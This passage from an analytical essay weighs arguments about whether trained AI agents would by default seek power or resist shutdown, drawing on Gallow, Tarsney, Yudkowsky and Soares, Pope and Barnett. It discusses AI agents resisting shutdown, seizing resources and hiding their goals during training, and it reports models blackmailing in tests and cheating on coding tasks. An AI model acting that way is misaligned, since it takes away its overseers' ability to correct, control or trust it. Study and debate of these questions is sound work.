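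The uniform draw is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. If each goal that favours shutdown were 1,000 times as likely as each of its counterparts, then with n = 99 the chance of avoiding shutdown would fall from 99% to about 9%. Experiments also suggest that learners do not treat new states as interchangeable. Brown and Young's maze agents preferred unfamiliar objects that shared a colour or shape with their training goal, a pattern that would not have appeared if the values of new objects could be swapped freely. This doesn't show that trained agents would accept shutdown, since a learner could also carry over a preference that leads it to resist.

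Turner later endorsed Belrose and Pope's critique of counting arguments in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where he wrote that the counting argument for scheming provides approximately zero evidence.

### What a random goal would lead an agent to do

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a different objection in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, then asks whether catastrophe would follow. He represents desires as numbers that measure how much the agent wants each possible outcome. He assumes that every outcome has the same expected desirability, that the probabilities are symmetric around the average, and that the agent's desire for one outcome is independent of its desire for another.

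In any single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to come out best. Gallow shows that actions that leave less to chance have an advantage, because averaging over many possible outcomes tends to cancel out high and low values. For example, an action with one certain outcome has twice the spread in desirability of an action with four equally likely outcomes, so it has a better chance of being the best available action and also of being the worst.

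Gallow finds two more tendencies, one towards preserving current desires and one towards actions that allow more choices later. The second fits the shutdown example, where carrying on kept three places available. But he argues that having more choices later is not the same as surviving or gaining resources. A highly disruptive agent might leave more to chance by surviving than by shutting down. Something can also be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he is unlikely to spend his life trying to earn it.

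Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at most weak support to the idea that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe by default. He argues that even random desires would not be enough to make catastrophe the default, so his objection does not depend on learned values being biased toward a few. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute one of the tendencies he accepts, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not preserve its goals to be good at pursuing them.

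Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim without assuming a uniform draw. His main condition is a weaker one, symmetry, which means that swapping the values of any two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals. This condition holds even if training strongly favours one goal, provided we have no idea which one. It fails once we have evidence about which outcomes training favours.

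One of his results does not depend on symmetry. Suppose that an agent can set the probability of each of three outcomes anywhere from 20% to 60%, and that more computers would widen the range to between 10% and 80%. With the computers, the agent can reach its favourite outcome, whichever that is, with a probability of 80% instead of 60%. If they cost nothing, any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes will choose to have them. A system with the goal of curing diseases would choose them, and so would one with the goal of making paperclips, so the result holds whether the goal is drawn uniformly, drawn from a concentrated distribution or already known.

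However, Tarsney points out that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one option rarely includes everything the other offers. He proves that no general notion of power can rank every pair of options without some information about the agent's goals. He expects power to predict behaviour better when an agent could gain almost complete control, because the agent could then bring about almost any outcome.

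Another limit follows from Gallow's treatment of outcomes. An agent may care how it gets something as well as what it gets. If "a disease is cured with stolen computers" and "a disease is cured with permission" count as different outcomes, stealing the computers makes some outcomes possible and others impossible. Whether the agent steals them then depends on its values, which depend on what training favours.

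### The argument from human evolution

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI resembles human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more descendants, but people came to want things such as ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from that criterion. They conclude that an advanced AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025).

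Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, object that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network that produces an AI's behaviour. They think learning in the brain is a closer comparison, because it directly changes the connections that control behaviour. If a child grows up where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest, we can predict fairly reliably that the child will come to agree.

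Quintin Pope made a similar case earlier in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). He notes that humans evolved only once, whereas billions of people have each learned values from their own experience. He also argues that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness for its own sake. None of our distant ancestors had that concept, so selection had no differences between individuals to act on. A language model, by contrast, does have concepts of honesty and of what its users want.

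These are good reasons to give evolution less weight, but they do not show that training produces the intended values. Gradient descent directly adjusted the weights of the coin-game agents, and they still learned to move to the right. The example of the child also depends on what children inherit. In a discussion of Pope's essay, one commenter imagined a snake with human-level intelligence growing up among people. Pope agreed that it would probably develop very different values, because it would lack the human brain's reward system. We can predict what a child will learn partly because we have seen how other children turn out.

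Another commenter, Wei Dai, was less reassured by evolution's apparent successes. People do reliably want food, sex and company, but perhaps only because these were easier targets than genetic fitness. Evolution also had an enormous number of attempts, and a single failure seldom threatened everything else.

The book's online material also lists troubling behaviour by real models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts, as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is recognisably human and rare. But Gray Swan later found cheating in more than half of some agents' runs. Even if models do draw their values from human behaviour, this does not make them safe. As a commenter on the essay remarked, one person with superhuman abilities could also be a disaster for everyone who did not share that person's preferences.

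The argument from evolution does not strictly require values to be drawn almost uniformly at random, because values can be unpredictable and still come out the same in every run. We have only one evolutionary history, so we cannot tell from it whether they would vary. The example shows only that a selection process can produce values that differ from what it selects for.

The claim that aligned values are vanishingly unlikely needs more than this. It would follow if training selected almost uniformly from a long list of goals, or if it heavily favored a few goals that were reliably bad. The book's online answers seem to rely partly on the first possibility. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay quotes the answers as explaining that an AI would not do what it was trained to do "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." The commenter objected that the same reasoning would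 have wrongly predicted that moving the coin in a small share of the levels could not fix the coin-game agents.

Another commenter answered that the count should give more weight to rules that networks are likely to learn, and thought the unwanted rules would still far outweigh the wanted ones. That is a claim about where the probability is concentrated, and the example of evolution can't settle it. Settling it would require evidence about how training behaves, including in situations where an AI could gain by hiding what it wants.
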